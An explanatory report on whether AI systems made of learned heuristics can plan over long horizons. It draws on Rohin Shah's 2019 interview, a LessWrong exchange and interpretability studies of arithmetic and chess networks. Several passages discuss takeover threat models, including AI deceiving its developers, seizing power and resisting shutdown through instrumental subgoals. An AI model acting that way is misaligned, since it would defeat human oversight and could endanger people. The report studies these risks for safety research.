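# Whether AI systems built from learned heuristics can plan over long horizons, and whether that makes them safe by default

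## The argument and the terms it depends on

Training leaves an AI system with many heuristics, which are learned rules that map features of the present situation to an action or judgement and usually work in situations like those in training. Some people who study AI safety have argued that a system made of such rules cannot form long-range plans against its makers, and will therefore be safe by default, meaning that it will avoid catastrophe without special effort to align it with human aims. Others reply that heuristics can combine to produce planning, as they do in people, and that safety would then need some other basis.

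A short version of the dispute grew out of an interview Rohin Shah gave on 6 August 2019. Shah was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and two of his three interviewers worked at AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI is likely to develop. They wanted to hear from people who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI. Shah spent much of the interview discussing how current systems come to behave as they do.

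The systems in question are neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic operations governed by adjustable numbers. The largest networks have many billions of these numbers. Developers set them by gradient descent. They measure how badly the network did on some examples, calculate which small change to each number would have made it do slightly better, make the changes, and repeat. In reinforcement learning, the measure is a reward, which is a score for what the system did. The training produces a policy, the function that turns the system's observations into actions.

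In older arguments for AI risk, a system consists of an objective and a general intelligence that can pursue any objective it is given, so a capable enough system with the wrong objective pursues it to catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah doubted that this describes what reinforcement learning produces. In his view, gradient descent gives the policy "a bunch of heuristics" that tend to go along with high reward, and the policy executes these rather than working out which action would bring the most reward. He compared this with evolution, which selected humans for reproducing, though humans have many drives and habits and mostly do not try to maximise their descendants. If advanced AI arrived soon and by roughly current methods, he expected it to be a mishmash of heuristics that no one could divide into an objective and an intelligence, just as no one can divide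 a person that way. In his newsletter some five months later, Shah added that the heuristics would become more and more general as systems improved, but still could not be neatly separated into an objective and an intelligence.

Shah still expected many trained systems to plan. In the same interview, he described a search through possible programs for playing tic-tac-toe. Early on, the search finds rules: take the centre square if it is free, complete a line if you have two in a row, block the opponent's two. Eventually it may find minimax, a procedure that plays out every continuation to the end of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The early rules are heuristics, while minimax is planning, which means choosing an action by representing later actions or outcomes and working out what leads to a favoured one. Shah thought training would often find a planning procedure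 because gradient descent is so slow and simple that the best way for it to solve many tasks is to produce a system that does some optimising of its own. He put the chance that AI of roughly human generality would be such a system at about 70%, supposing it came within two decades through essentially current techniques.

### A three-step argument and its withdrawal

Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, announced the transcript that October, and readers discussed it on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. In *All of Isnasene's Comments + Replies*, a commenter named Isnasene used the remark about heuristics to make an argument for safety that Shah had not made.

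1. A superintelligent AI that is just a set of well-developed heuristics is unlikely to be strategic enough for planning over very long terms.
2. If training punishes anything that resembles misleading people, a system that cannot plan so far ahead is unlikely to find a rewarding strategy that involves misleading them.
3. If the system does pick up a heuristic for misleading people, that heuristic is unlikely to be good enough, straight away, to sustain a deception all the way to human extinction. It will serve short-term gains first, and people will notice and devise safety measures in time.

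Much of the argument depends on the claim about planning, because it is a premise of the claim that the system will not discover deceptive strategies. The claim that deception will begin small depends on it less. That claim could be true even of an AI that plans well, provided the AI's skill at deceiving people improves gradually and the AI uses that skill before mastering it.

Isnasene already had doubts, and allowed in the same comment that many advanced heuristics together might approximate a strategic, long-term agent. The human example given was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote at length on rationality, developed a new decision theory and founded a research institute. Isnasene saw more danger in mathematicians writing strategic heuristics by hand and getting them right at once than in training that refines heuristics gradually, which people could watch and switch off. Shah put the chance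 of the handwritten approach working within five years below 1%.

He also rejected outright the claim about planning. He wrote that powerful AI systems will come to plan over very long terms even if they are bundles of heuristics, because he is a bundle of heuristics himself and can do it. His belief that AI is safe by default did not depend on these systems failing to plan that far ahead. He did accept the claim about timing, that dangerous abilities would develop gradually enough to give clear signs before they threatened anyone's survival.

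A third participant, Erick Ball, gave a reason to expect long-term planning, not just to consider it possible. Ball argued that customers will want a general AI to do whatever they ask. If training shapes the AI's heuristics to satisfy human requests, and some requests require long-term planning, the AI will learn to do it. A system that could handle only simple requests would hardly count as superintelligent. Isnasene conceded to both other participants that the claim about planning was wrong. Isnasene had meant to make the subtler point that an AI that learns to plan over short periods may not be able to extend the skill to longer ones, but gave up that claim too, because Isnasene expected that a superintelligent system doing human-level tasks would be able to do so.

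The exchange was only a few paragraphs long, between people who largely agreed, and no one cited an experiment. Shah's comparison with himself shows that something made of heuristics can plan for decades, but not that gradient descent will build such a thing, and brains differ from neural networks in ways that might matter. Ball's point about customers fills part of that gap, because it gives a reason for training to push in that direction. The concession is still informative, because the person who proposed the argument from weak planning dropped it within a few replies, and the optimist whose interview inspired it never held it.

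### What the 90% covered

Shah also quantified his optimism, and the figure has circulated in several forms. Bergal asked him how likely things were to go well by default, without additional intervention such as safety research by people like those in the room. He said 80 to 90%, then perhaps 90%, and remarked that this felt far too confident for a forecast of something no one can predict. Later in the conversation, he explained that he was imagining a world where the AI safety field vanishes but its work so far remains, as do conscientious AI researchers who notice failures and correct them.

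The estimate assumed that developers would do a fair amount of safety work in the ordinary course of building AI, so it did not mean that they could skip it. The scenario leaves out extra work by longtermists, people who try to reduce the risk of extinction because they give great moral weight to the far future.

The harm in question was also narrow. In its summary above the transcript, AI Impacts described it as human extinction caused by AI systems "adversarially optimizing against humans". Shah later explained that this phrase means the AI is trying to accomplish one thing, people want another, and the two conflict. That excludes a future in which people gradually hand the economy over to AI systems until people no longer have much say in it, an outcome Shah said still seemed entirely possible. It also excludes a future in which AI serves the values of some groups and neglects the rest.

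The announcement, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019), left out both limits. It reported a 90% chance that AI systems "will be safe without additional intervention". When a reader compared the different wordings in the discussion below the post, Shah picked the narrow one as the best. He added that at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%, but probably not 70% or 99%.

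Shah did not consider the remaining 10% risk small. He wrote that from an altruistic point of view the risk ought to be below 1%, which made his own estimate orders of magnitude too high. He said he worked on alignment because he expected the people and institutions involved to pay far less attention to such risks than they should. If longtermists' efforts halve the danger, his estimate falls to 1 in 20. These estimates assume gradual progress. If the most powerful AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, Shah guessed, the chance of doom would be about 70%. He had much less confidence in that guess because he could not picture such a world.

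The optimists mainly agreed that progress would be gradual. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reviews conversations with Shah, Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. All five seemed to expect AI to develop without a sudden jump, and several expected people to fix problems as they appeared. But they did not all mean the same thing by a good default. In Shah's summary, Christiano estimated that AI risk lowers the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, which is not the same as a 10% chance of extinction. Gleave expected researchers to solve safety problems eventually but thought the field focused too little on building reliable systems. People who agree that AI is safe by default may therefore disagree about how much of this ordinary effort a good outcome requires.

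### What a missing objective is worth

Robert Long, another interviewer, asked Shah why the lack of a separable objective should make AI systems safer. "I don't know that it does," Shah answered. He thought it mainly weakened the existing arguments for danger. In the clearest of those arguments, an AI maximises some fixed objective and therefore adopts instrumental subgoals, which are useful for many different goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. People are at most somewhat like that. They pursue money and influence half-heartedly, and others can talk them into wanting something else. Shah said he had only a feeling that AI systems built from heuristics might likewise be easier to correct.

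Sara Haxhia, the third interviewer, pointed out that a human with enough power would be dangerous without maximising anything, and Shah agreed. A colleague identified only as DF in the Bergal discussion went further, arguing that if intelligence and goals were a mishmash, the goals would be harder for engineers to replace, or even to check for problems. If the two were cleanly separate, engineers could swap a bad goal for a better one.

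Shah responded with a different argument. A system built from heuristics might look throughout its training as if it were pursuing some simple goal. In unfamiliar surroundings, it would do only some of what a true maximiser of that goal would do, because its heuristics were selected for the training environment and might not work elsewhere. This seems right, but it is not obviously good news. Such a system is less likely to pursue power single-mindedly, but its behaviour is also harder to predict in situations that no one has tested.

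### Where a plan could be, and how to find one

When Shah and his critics argued in 2019, they could not look at a plan inside a machine. Checking their claims requires a few more terms, most of them about language models. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. They usually then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, to answer questions and carry out tasks.

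A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. The network has a fixed number of layers, or stages of computation, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence during one pass. A language model typically makes one pass for each word or word fragment it produces. It can get around the limit by writing out intermediate reasoning and reading it back as input, which researchers call chain of thought. The written text then serves as working memory.

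A plan could therefore exist in the chain of thought, where a person can read it, although the text isn't guaranteed to be a full account of what the model is doing. It could also exist only in the network's internal activity, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. This second case is called latent planning, and finding it takes special tools.

One of these is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from a network's internal activity. Suppose a network steers a delivery robot through an office building, and a probe can tell from the network's activity at the front door which room the robot will visit last. That activity then contains information about the destination, but the network may not be using it. To find out, researchers can use activation patching, which replaces part of the network's internal activity in one run with the corresponding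 activity from another. They take activity from a run that ended in the kitchen and insert it into a run headed for the archive. If the robot now heads for the kitchen, the inserted activity was helping to steer it. When both tests succeed for a specific future step, there is good evidence of look-ahead, meaning that the network represents the step in advance and that this representation influences its present choice.

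Finding that a network represents a concept, or even that it plans with that concept, does not show what the plans are for. Shah imagined researchers finding a neuron that detects whether one person in a dialogue is trying to deceive another. DF objected that many honest systems would contain the same detector, since the concept of deception is useful for understanding people.

### Three things that "long horizon" can mean

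People use the word "horizon" for three different quantities, which causes much of the confusion in this area. Task length is the number of steps in a job, or the time a skilled person would need to do it. Planning depth is how many future steps a system represents before it acts. Goal horizon is how far into the future a system's target outcomes lie.

A task's length, planning depth and goal horizon can vary independently, as three gardening jobs show. Weeding a whole plot takes most of a week, but it needs almost no planning depth because the gardener just pulls each weed on sight, and the goal is near, a tidy plot by the weekend. Getting a heavy pot out of a crowded greenhouse takes ten minutes and also has a near goal, but it needs much more planning depth because the gardener has to work out beforehand which six other pots to move and in what order. Planting an acorn so that somebody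 will have shade in eighty years takes a minute and hardly any thought, but its goal horizon is longer than the gardener's remaining life.

Arguments about AI often shift from one of these to another. Isnasene began with planning depth, which is how far ahead a system can work things out, and ended with deceptions that serve short-term gains, which concerns how distant the goals are. Ball inferred the planning skill a system will acquire from the length of the tasks customers will request. That inference is plausible but needs support, because a system might get through some long jobs, such as weeding, by looking at the current state of the work, doing the next sensible thing and looking again.

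Conflating these three properties matters most when the subject is danger. A takeover of the kind that worries safety researchers would probably require an AI that can sustain a long effort, can anticipate how people will respond, and has a goal distant enough to make the effort worthwhile. Evidence that AI systems complete longer tasks bears directly on the first requirement, but it may bear on the other two only through further argument.

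### Separate grounds for expecting safety

Once these quantities are distinguished, the case for default safety separates into several arguments that rest on different facts, so one can fail while another holds.

1. AI systems will not make long plans. Their heuristics do not reach far enough ahead for a sustained deception or a seizure of power. This is the claim that Isnasene withdrew, and it is about planning depth, so a system that demonstrably plans far ahead would count against it however harmless its goals were.
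2. AI systems will have short-range goals. They may plan very well and still act only for outcomes close at hand. Shah, by then head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, argued along these lines from the length of training runs in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.
3. AI systems will have no single objective. If their behaviour does not serve one overriding aim, they have less reason to gather power for it or to defend it against correction. Shah's doubts of 2019 belong here, along with his admission that he did not know how much safety they buy.
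4. AI systems will fail inconsistently. When they go wrong they will do so differently from one attempt to the next, and scattered errors do not add up to the pursuit of a wrong goal. An AI like that could still cause a terrible accident. It would be unlikely to carry out a plot.
5. AI systems will give early warning. They will fail in small ways before they can fail in fatal ones, and people will put the cause right. This ground needs no limit at all on how well AI plans, and in 2019 most of Shah's optimism rested on it. It is also the only one of the five that depends on how people behave: developers have to repair the underlying fault when they could patch the symptom and redeploy, and Shah said that he did not know why his intuition about which they would do differed so much from that of his critics.

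## How learned heuristics can add up to a plan

The claim that AI systems will not make long plans starts from the accurate observation that training tends to fill networks with partial rules. Gradient descent only makes small changes that would have lowered the error on recent examples. Suppose a network is learning subtraction, and one part of it raises the scores of large answers whenever the first number is large. This rule is not enough to subtract, but it makes the right answer slightly more likely, so gradient descent strengthens it. Another part may get the last digit right in some cases, and gradient descent strengthens that too. The two rules don't need to be coordinated, because the network adds up the contributions of many units before it produces an output. The school method of subtracting column by column and borrowing where necessary gives almost no benefit until most of its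 parts are in place. Gradient descent can still arrive at such a method, but it starts strengthening the partial rules earlier.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence for this picture. It examines how four language models answer problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out any steps.

The researchers used activation patching between pairs of problems, such as 226 − 68 and 21 + 17, to find which parts of the network matter for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, a few components carry the numbers and the operator to the final position in the text, and the middle and later layers produce the answer there. When the researchers kept these parts and replaced the activity of every other part with its average, the model retained 96% of its performance.

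They then looked at single neurons, the individual units within a layer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each of the four basic operations. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that a person can recognise. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. An automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind. No single rule identifies 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but many rules each raise its score a little. If another rule raised the scores of answers ending in 8, for example, only 158, 168 and 178 would be raised by both.

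Disabling neurons confirmed that the rules contribute to the answers. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applies to fell by an average of 29 points from a starting level of 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Several unrelated rules support each answer, so the model can usually still answer correctly without one of them. Disabling neurons from all the rules relevant to a problem reduced accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public snapshots from its training, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage the researchers examined. The rules had built up gradually, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

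Rules like these may not carry over to longer numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes tests on a small Llama model after extra training on arithmetic. Probes could read the last digit of each number from the model's internal activity, but found almost no trace of the last digit of the sum. Improving the model's internal representations did not stop its accuracy from collapsing on additions with more digits. The model may still have had a procedure for addition but failed to represent the longer numbers.

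There are other reasons to be cautious about this study. Llama3-8B reads any number up to 1,000 as a single unit, which makes column-by-column work difficult, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read separate digits may work differently. They also note that small networks trained only on modular addition, the kind used with clock times, have learned real algorithms. Most importantly for this dispute, a subtraction takes one forward pass and needs no plan, so the study shows what the parts of a network can look like, but not what they can do when they run repeatedly and share a memory.

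### Three rules and a to-do list

A simple agent shows how much repetition and memory can add. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a parcel to a locked archive. Unlocking the archive takes a keycard, and the front desk hands out keycards only to those with a permit from the manager. The robot keeps a list of jobs and follows three rules:

1. If it can do the top job on the list, it does it.
2. If it cannot, it puts the missing precondition on top.
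3. If the top job is finished, it removes it.

| List, with the top job first | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Deliver parcel | The archive is locked, so it adds "unlock archive" |
| Unlock archive, deliver parcel | It has no keycard, so it adds "get keycard" |
| Get keycard, unlock archive, deliver parcel | It has no permit, so it adds "get permit" |
| Get permit, get keycard, unlock archive, deliver parcel | It gets the permit and removes the job |
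| Get keycard, unlock archive, deliver parcel | It gets the keycard and removes the job |
| Unlock archive, deliver parcel | It unlocks the archive and removes the job |
| Deliver parcel | It delivers the parcel and removes the job |

At each step, the robot checks only the top job on its list and what that job lacks, yet it completes the chain. It would complete a chain of any length if the list had room. A chain of n jobs takes n − 1 additions to the list, n actions and n removals, so the work grows only in proportion to the chain's length.

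When the robot sets off for the manager's office, the later jobs are already on its list and are the reason it is going. That is planning in this report's sense, and its depth is the length of the list, even though none of the three rules plans by itself. A similar mechanism could explain how Shah can be, as he says, a bundle of heuristics and still plan over long terms.

To use these rules, the robot also needs a memory for the list, a way to apply the rules repeatedly, and knowledge of what each job requires. A neural network could keep the list in its internal activity, but its fixed number of layers limits how many times it can apply a rule in one forward pass. It can get around this limit by writing out a chain of thought. Someone programmed the knowledge of each job into this robot, whereas a trained network would have to learn it.

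The procedure is also fragile. If the only keycard is inside the archive, the robot keeps adding jobs to its list forever.

### When finishing one job undoes another

A more instructive failure arises when two goals interfere with each other. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman identified in the 1970s. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands by itself on the table. The agent can move only one block at a time, and its goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

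Suppose the list is "put A on B", then "put B on C". C is in the way, so the agent moves C to the table, puts A on B and removes the first job. A is now on top of B, so the agent moves A to the table, puts B on C and removes the second job. The list is empty, so the agent stops with A still on the table.

Reversing the order does not help. The agent puts B on C first, which leaves A at the bottom of a stack of three. To free A it has to take B off C, so it ends with A on B and C alone.

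The correct solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and then A onto B. The first and last moves serve one subgoal, and the middle move serves the other. An agent that finishes one subgoal before starting the next cannot produce this sequence.

One simple repair is to check the whole goal when the list runs out and redo any part that is no longer true. An agent that started with "put A on B" would then find A on the table and put it back on B, succeeding after five moves. This works because moving a block is reversible. If the blocks stuck together on contact, the check would come too late to save the tower.

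A better repair is to work out the order before the agent moves anything. The agent lists the three moves in no fixed order and predicts what each would change. It then applies a further rule that if one move would block another, the blocked move goes first. Putting A on B would prevent B from moving, so B has to go onto C first. Putting B on C would prevent C from moving, so C has to go to the table before B moves. This leaves only the correct order. Planning programs have used this approach, called partial-order planning, for decades.

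The repair is itself a heuristic, but it requires the agent to hold several future moves in memory at once and predict the effects of moves it has not made. Adding rules can therefore turn a shallow planner into a better one if the agent has these abilities. The example does not show that gradient descent would find either the rules or the abilities.

### Searching, and imitating a search

A chess program can search when its turn comes, generating possible continuations, evaluating where they lead and picking the most promising move. Alternatively, developers can run a search beforehand on millions of positions and train a network to reproduce its choices. The network then picks a move without explicit search.

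In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well such imitation can work. They used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, and trained networks on the resulting 15 billion evaluations. Their largest network solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, though barely 1% of the starting positions were in its training data. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people.

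The network was still much weaker than Stockfish, which it had learned to imitate. It rated 2299 in a tournament among programs, while Stockfish rated 2711 with the same thinking time it had used to produce the training data. With that gap, the stronger player should score about nine out of ten points. Search also helps networks that learned by playing themselves. Leela Chess Zero's networks rated at most 2418 in the same tournament without search and 2858 with it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports a similar gap for MuZero, which gained much more from longer searches in Go than in the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

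Unlike the office robot, the imitating network also had no record of what it was in the middle of doing. Its only input was the current position. When several moves led to a win, it sometimes switched between winning lines and ended up with a draw or even a loss. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the best moves in overwhelmingly won positions.

A search that has the right rules can work out an unfamiliar position from scratch, while an imitator has to rely on whatever carries over from its training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network on data that excluded certain unusual positions, such as boards with three white queens. On ordinary test positions, every move it chose was legal and 56% matched Stockfish's first choice. On boards with extra pieces,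 97% were legal but only 30% matched. On artificial boards crowded with knights and rooks, the figures were 90% and 2%. The network's grasp of the rules carried over far better than its judgement about what to play. But on puzzles with the same kinds of unusual features, it found Stockfish's first choice almost as often as on ordinary puzzles.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, give two reasons why imitating a search differs from playing well without one. The moves a search favours are only a rough guide to the best moves for a player that will not search later. An imitator also makes mistakes that lead it into positions the search would rarely have reached, so it has had little training on them. They trained a network by self-play without search for about 2,000 steps, which raised its accuracy on four-move checkmates from 77% to 81%.

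A system trained to imitate a search can make a sacrifice that helps it many moves later, because the search had already worked out the continuation. Its behaviour therefore need not be short-sighted just because it lacks an explicit search. But a plot against an AI system's developers would probably lead into situations unlike anything in training, where imitation is least reliable. A system that could work out consequences afresh would be more worrying in those situations.

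Many systems combine learned heuristics with search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes a training cycle in which a search finds better moves than the network would choose, the network learns to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next search. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess, Go and shogi, learned this way.

### Planning without a separate planner

A network that learned to work out consequences inside its own layers would blur the distinction further. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) offers a definition that allows for this: a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours "by predicting whether they will lead to some favored set of outcomes".

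Learned heuristics most clearly add up to a plan in a system with separate parts for each task. PlaNet, for example, has a learned model of the current state, another that predicts how actions will change it, and a third that predicts reward. It generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and refines them towards higher predicted reward. If the reward model has learned to recognise desirable outcomes in the world, those outcomes count as PlaNet's goals.

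Ngo and colleagues argue that a single network trained without any planner could meet the same definition. It would have to represent outcomes, predictions and plans somewhere in its adjustable numbers and internal activity, but not necessarily in separate parts. They cite networks that learned to predict the results of their actions in a car-racing game without being trained to predict anything. They considered it an open question how far existing networks plan in this way, but expected such planning to become more common because it makes efficient use of limited data and because developers want systems that can handle tasks with distant consequences.

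The definition concerns what happens inside the system, so good results alone cannot satisfy it. A chess network that picks moves because it predicts they will lead to checkmate is planning towards a goal, but one that picks the same moves purely by recognising patterns is not, however often it wins.

### What competence at long goals requires

It would be useful to know when good results imply a particular kind of internal mechanism. The researcher John Wentworth set out to prove that a system able to steer distant parts of the world into a narrow range of states very likely contains both a search process and a world model, which predicts what actions will do. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes proving this as an unsolved problem that carried a prize.

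In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result about the world model alone. They assume a world with a finite number of states, where taking an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can see the current state, always has at least two actions, and can eventually reach any state from any other. The last condition excludes irreversible events, such as a breakage that no one can repair.

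The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. δ therefore limits how far the agent can fall short.

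Under these assumptions, an outsider can recover a model of the world just by giving the agent goals and watching its choices. If P is the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Consider an event with a probability of one half and an agent whose chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible. If the agent handles goals of depth 51, it must encode that probability with an error of at most about 0.105. At depth 5,001, the maximum error falls to about 0.011. An agent guaranteed only 10% of the best possible chance must meet the same 0.105 limit if it handles goals of depth 451. Even a poor agent must therefore contain accurate predictions if its goals are deep enough, although its predictions of rare events may be inaccurate. The bound gives no information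 at depth one, and Richens and colleagues proved separately that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes need not encode these probabilities at all.

The proof relies on offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose the archive door sticks, and someone wants to know how often a push opens it. They let the robot choose between turning left and then pushing the door on ten separate occasions with at most r successes, or turning right and then pushing it on ten separate occasions with more than r successes. The robot cannot influence whether a push works, so it does best by choosing the likelier result, and its first turn shows which result is likelier.

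The outsider then repeats the offer with different values of r. If a push works 70% of the time, the chance of more than six successes in ten is about 65%, so the robot turns right when r is six. The chance of at most seven is about 62%, so it turns left when r is seven. The robot switches at the median number of successes, seven out of ten, which gives an estimate of 0.7. A finer estimate needs more pushes and therefore a deeper goal. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but its guaranteed level of competence limits the error.

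Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that didn't meet its assumptions. In a random world with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely on some goals at every depth tested. The recovered models still had low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the world's state, provided δ is below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related results for agents that perform well on average across structured families of prediction tasks.

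None of this proves that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows that the policy contains a model, but not what the agent uses it for. The model might be a compact simulator, or an outsider might have to piece it together from thousands of separate responses. In one of Cifuentes's proofs, an agent that cannot fully see the state of the world can still do as well as possible on the proof's goals by making one informed choice at the start and then moving at random. The agent needs to know the right probability to make that choice, but it has no plan for reaching the door.

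The theorem also doesn't show what the agent would pursue on its own, because someone else supplies every goal. It does rule out one version of the heuristic picture, in which an agent is reliably competent at a wide range of deep goals but its policy contains no accurate information about what its actions will do. If a collection of heuristics is that competent, they must together contain that information.

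### Rules at one level, a plan at another

A system can rely on heuristics and still be a planner. The chess engine Stockfish searches through future moves and uses a neural network to quickly estimate how good the resulting positions are. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021), Shah applied the same idea to people, describing human cognition as "basically a bag of general heuristics".

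Finding heuristics inside a network therefore cannot by itself show that the network does not plan. A researcher who examined the office robot one rule at a time would correctly report that no single rule plans. To find the plan, the researcher would have to discover the robot's list of jobs, change one of the later jobs, and see whether the robot set off in a different direction.

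## Planning found inside game-playing networks

Researchers have run this kind of test on networks that play games. Games suit the test because researchers already know what a plan would consist of, such as a line of moves in chess or a route in a box-pushing puzzle. They can also check their findings against the moves the network goes on to make.

### A later move that shapes the first one

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. On its own, the network chooses each move in a single forward pass through 15 layers and still plays far better than most amateurs.

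In one of their puzzles, White can win only by moving a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it. White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one. Leela keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. If it chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, its numbers for h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece lands there until the third move.

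Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a second position with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They picked a change that stopped Leela from choosing the right move but hardly affected the choice of a much smaller and weaker chess network. Such a change affects the tactics without affecting much that a simple rule would use. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced its activations with those from the changed position, one square and one layer at a time.

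In layer 10, replacing the activity on the third move's target square cut the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability Leela gives the move, so this cut would take a move from 50% to 13%. The square the researchers had changed and the square where the first move lands were bound to matter somewhere in the network. Excluding those two and the third move's target, replacing the activity on the most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%.

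The information also has to reach the first move. Networks like Leela use attention heads to copy information from one square to another. In one head in layer 12, a single number controls how much information passes from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting that number to zero cut the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had much less effect.

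Other heads match the movement of a particular piece. A "knight head", for example, links squares a knight's move apart. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers took the heads for the piece that would make that move and blocked them from carrying information out of its target square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, which suggests that Leela uses the heads to compute what the piece could do from there.

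A probe could predict the move two turns ahead from Leela's internal activity with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

### What the choice of puzzles leaves open

These results come from 22,500 puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected from 900,000. They dropped a puzzle if the small network gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves, because simple rules might be enough to solve it. They also dropped it if Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%, since a network that doesn't find the winning line would not be expected to represent it. Finally, they dropped puzzles where the small network gave the opponent's expected reply less than 50%, because an uncertain reply makes the third move uncertain too, and no probe could predict it reliably.

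This is a sensible way to test whether Leela ever looks ahead, but it does not show how often Leela does so in an ordinary game, where many positions need no calculation.

The filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a piece that the first player has given up. In the other 17%, most of the effects were considerably weaker, and the finding about the single number in layer 12 did not hold at all. Leela may therefore have machinery specialised for sacrifices, in which case these experiments reveal less about how it handles other tactics.

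*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found that Leela handles the groups differently. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, and more when the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer matters more in longer lines that don't end in checkmate.

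Cruz also used probes to look for information about later moves, and found it for the fifth move and, much more faintly, the seventh, which is the player's fourth turn. The same head appears to carry information back from these later moves when they form a similar pattern of captures. This is some evidence of a general mechanism, because we wouldn't expect separate rules for each distance to share parts.

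Another 609 puzzles had two good first moves, and Leela was almost evenly divided between them. Cruz disrupted Leela's activity on the square where one line's third move would land, and this often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. A player comparing the two lines would react the same way.

Cruz concedes that none of this can distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The evidence for look-ahead is strong, but planning also requires working out which moves lead to a better result. The experiment with two lines is some evidence that the network does this, but two familiar patterns competing for the same decision might produce a similar effect.

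### Solutions that the last layers discard

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found that Leela can work out the right move and then play another. The researchers cancelled the contributions of the later layers to see which move Leela would choose if it stopped early. In many puzzles, Leela would have chosen the winning move if it had stopped at a middle layer, but it chose a different move after the final layer.

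They used filters like those of Jenner and colleagues to collect 8,648 such puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required Leela to find the rest of the winning line when given the first move. Leela has a second output that estimates who will win, and in 97% of the discarded cases this output was more favorable after the right move than after the move Leela chose.

The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. The third move's target square had an unusually large influence, the head in layer 12 still carried information back from it, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Most of the overriding happened very late. In 63.4% of the puzzles, Leela still ranked the right move first just before the last stage of the last layer.

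About 87% of the discarded solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, so they measured how the moves favoured at each layer would affect features such as the safety of the player's own king and the opponent's threats. Middle layers favoured attack, while late layers gave more weight to safety.

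They then reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats by adding a fixed adjustment to the activity in layer 13. With this change alone, Leela solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led Leela to solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved.

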